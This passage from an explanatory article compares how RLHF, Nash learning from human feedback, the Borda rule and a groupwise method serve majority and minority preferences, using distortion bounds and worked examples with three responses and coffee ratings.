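This guarantee is for the worst-case population, and it isn't strong. At η = 10, NLHF could still achieve as little as a fifth of the highest possible average utility. The guarantee also doesn't show that NLHF is best for typical populations, or when developers have ratings or other evidence of how strongly people prefer one response to another.

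### When a KL limit or the choice of pairs restricts the policy

Gölz and colleagues also compare methods that must keep the KL divergence from the reference policy below a fixed limit. They prove that a solution with a KL penalty is also the solution for some such limit, so the bounds apply to the usual penalised methods. They compare each method with the best policy that stays equally close to the reference.

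NLHF keeps the same distortion bound for every reference policy and every KL limit, because its opponents can include the best policy within the limit. RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. Consider three responses:

| | Value to one person in 5,000 | Value to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.1 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 |

Let η = 10, and suppose c appears in the data 30,000 times as often as a or b, so almost all comparisons involving a or b are against c. The tiny minority almost always prefers b to c, which raises b's win rate against c to 0.025 per cent, just above a's 0.022 per cent. The fitted reward therefore ranks b above a, although 73 per cent of people would choose a over b.

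Without a KL limit this does no harm, since c has the highest reward and the highest average utility. But if the reference policy almost never produces c and otherwise splits evenly between a and b, a KL limit of log 2 lets training put almost all the probability on either a or b but hardly any on c. RLHF then almost always produces b, while NLHF would choose a, whose average utility is 500 times that of b.

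The construction works only when the sampled responses differ greatly from the reference policy's. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the reference policy. If developers choose pairs jointly instead of drawing the two responses independently, no function of η limits RLHF's distortion. NLHF's bound still holds if every pair appears in the data, because NLHF uses each pair's preference share separately.

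### Broad acceptability

Higher distortion doesn't necessarily make the Borda rule worse in practice. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours options that are broadly acceptable over those that win particular contests. In the three-colour example, it picks red, which is the first choice of two people and the second choice of the other three. Blue is the Condorcet winner because three people rank it first, but the other two rank it last.

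Suppose each person values their first choice at 1, their second at s and their last at 0. Red's average value is (2 + 3s)/5 and blue's is 3/5, so red has the higher average whenever s is greater than 1/3. More generally, if everyone's utilities fall in equal steps from first to last, the Borda order with equal sampling is the same as the order of average utility. This is a good reason to keep a dominated response such as red, or D in the test matrix.

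However, the steps depend on which responses are on the list. Adding an unpopular response puts another step between two existing responses for some people, even though their feelings about those two haven't changed. D leads in the test matrix only because E is there. The Borda rule also doesn't always protect people who strongly object. With only two responses it is the same as majority rule, so if people choose consistently it gives M to everyone, including the 49 per cent who value it at zero. The complaint that the rule favours bland answers applies here too.

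### Different responses for different groups

If developers know something about the user, they may not have to choose between majority and minority. Brodkey and colleagues use information such as account settings and saved preferences to place users in groups, which may overlap. Their method, *groupwise learning from human feedback* (GLHF), trains one policy whose response distribution can vary with the user's groups. In the example with M and N, if developers can tell from people's groups which response they prefer, everyone can get their favourite.

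Running NLHF separately for each group fails when groups overlap, because someone who belongs to two groups can receive only one policy. Training a policy for every combination of K groups could mean solving up to 2^K problems. GLHF instead keeps a distribution for each group, combines the distributions of the groups a user belongs to, and then updates them from that user's single comparison. With enough data, no fixed distribution within the KL limit beats the resulting policy by more than a small margin on average in any group. The data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it also grows as the smallest group gets smaller.

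The policy achieves NLHF's distortion bound within every group at once, measured against the best fixed distribution for each group. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite and the KL limit allows the policy to give it, the group's distortion approaches one. Brodkey and colleagues tested this with people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08 for GLHF and 1.28 for NLHF.

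Such a policy can give D to people who prefer it and still win at least half its comparisons with A, B or C across the whole population. The argument for excluding D assumed that everyone receives responses from the same distribution. However, GLHF helps only when group membership helps predict preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if it doesn't, no method can improve on the original worst-case bound, and a minority inside a named group can still be outvoted by the rest of that group.
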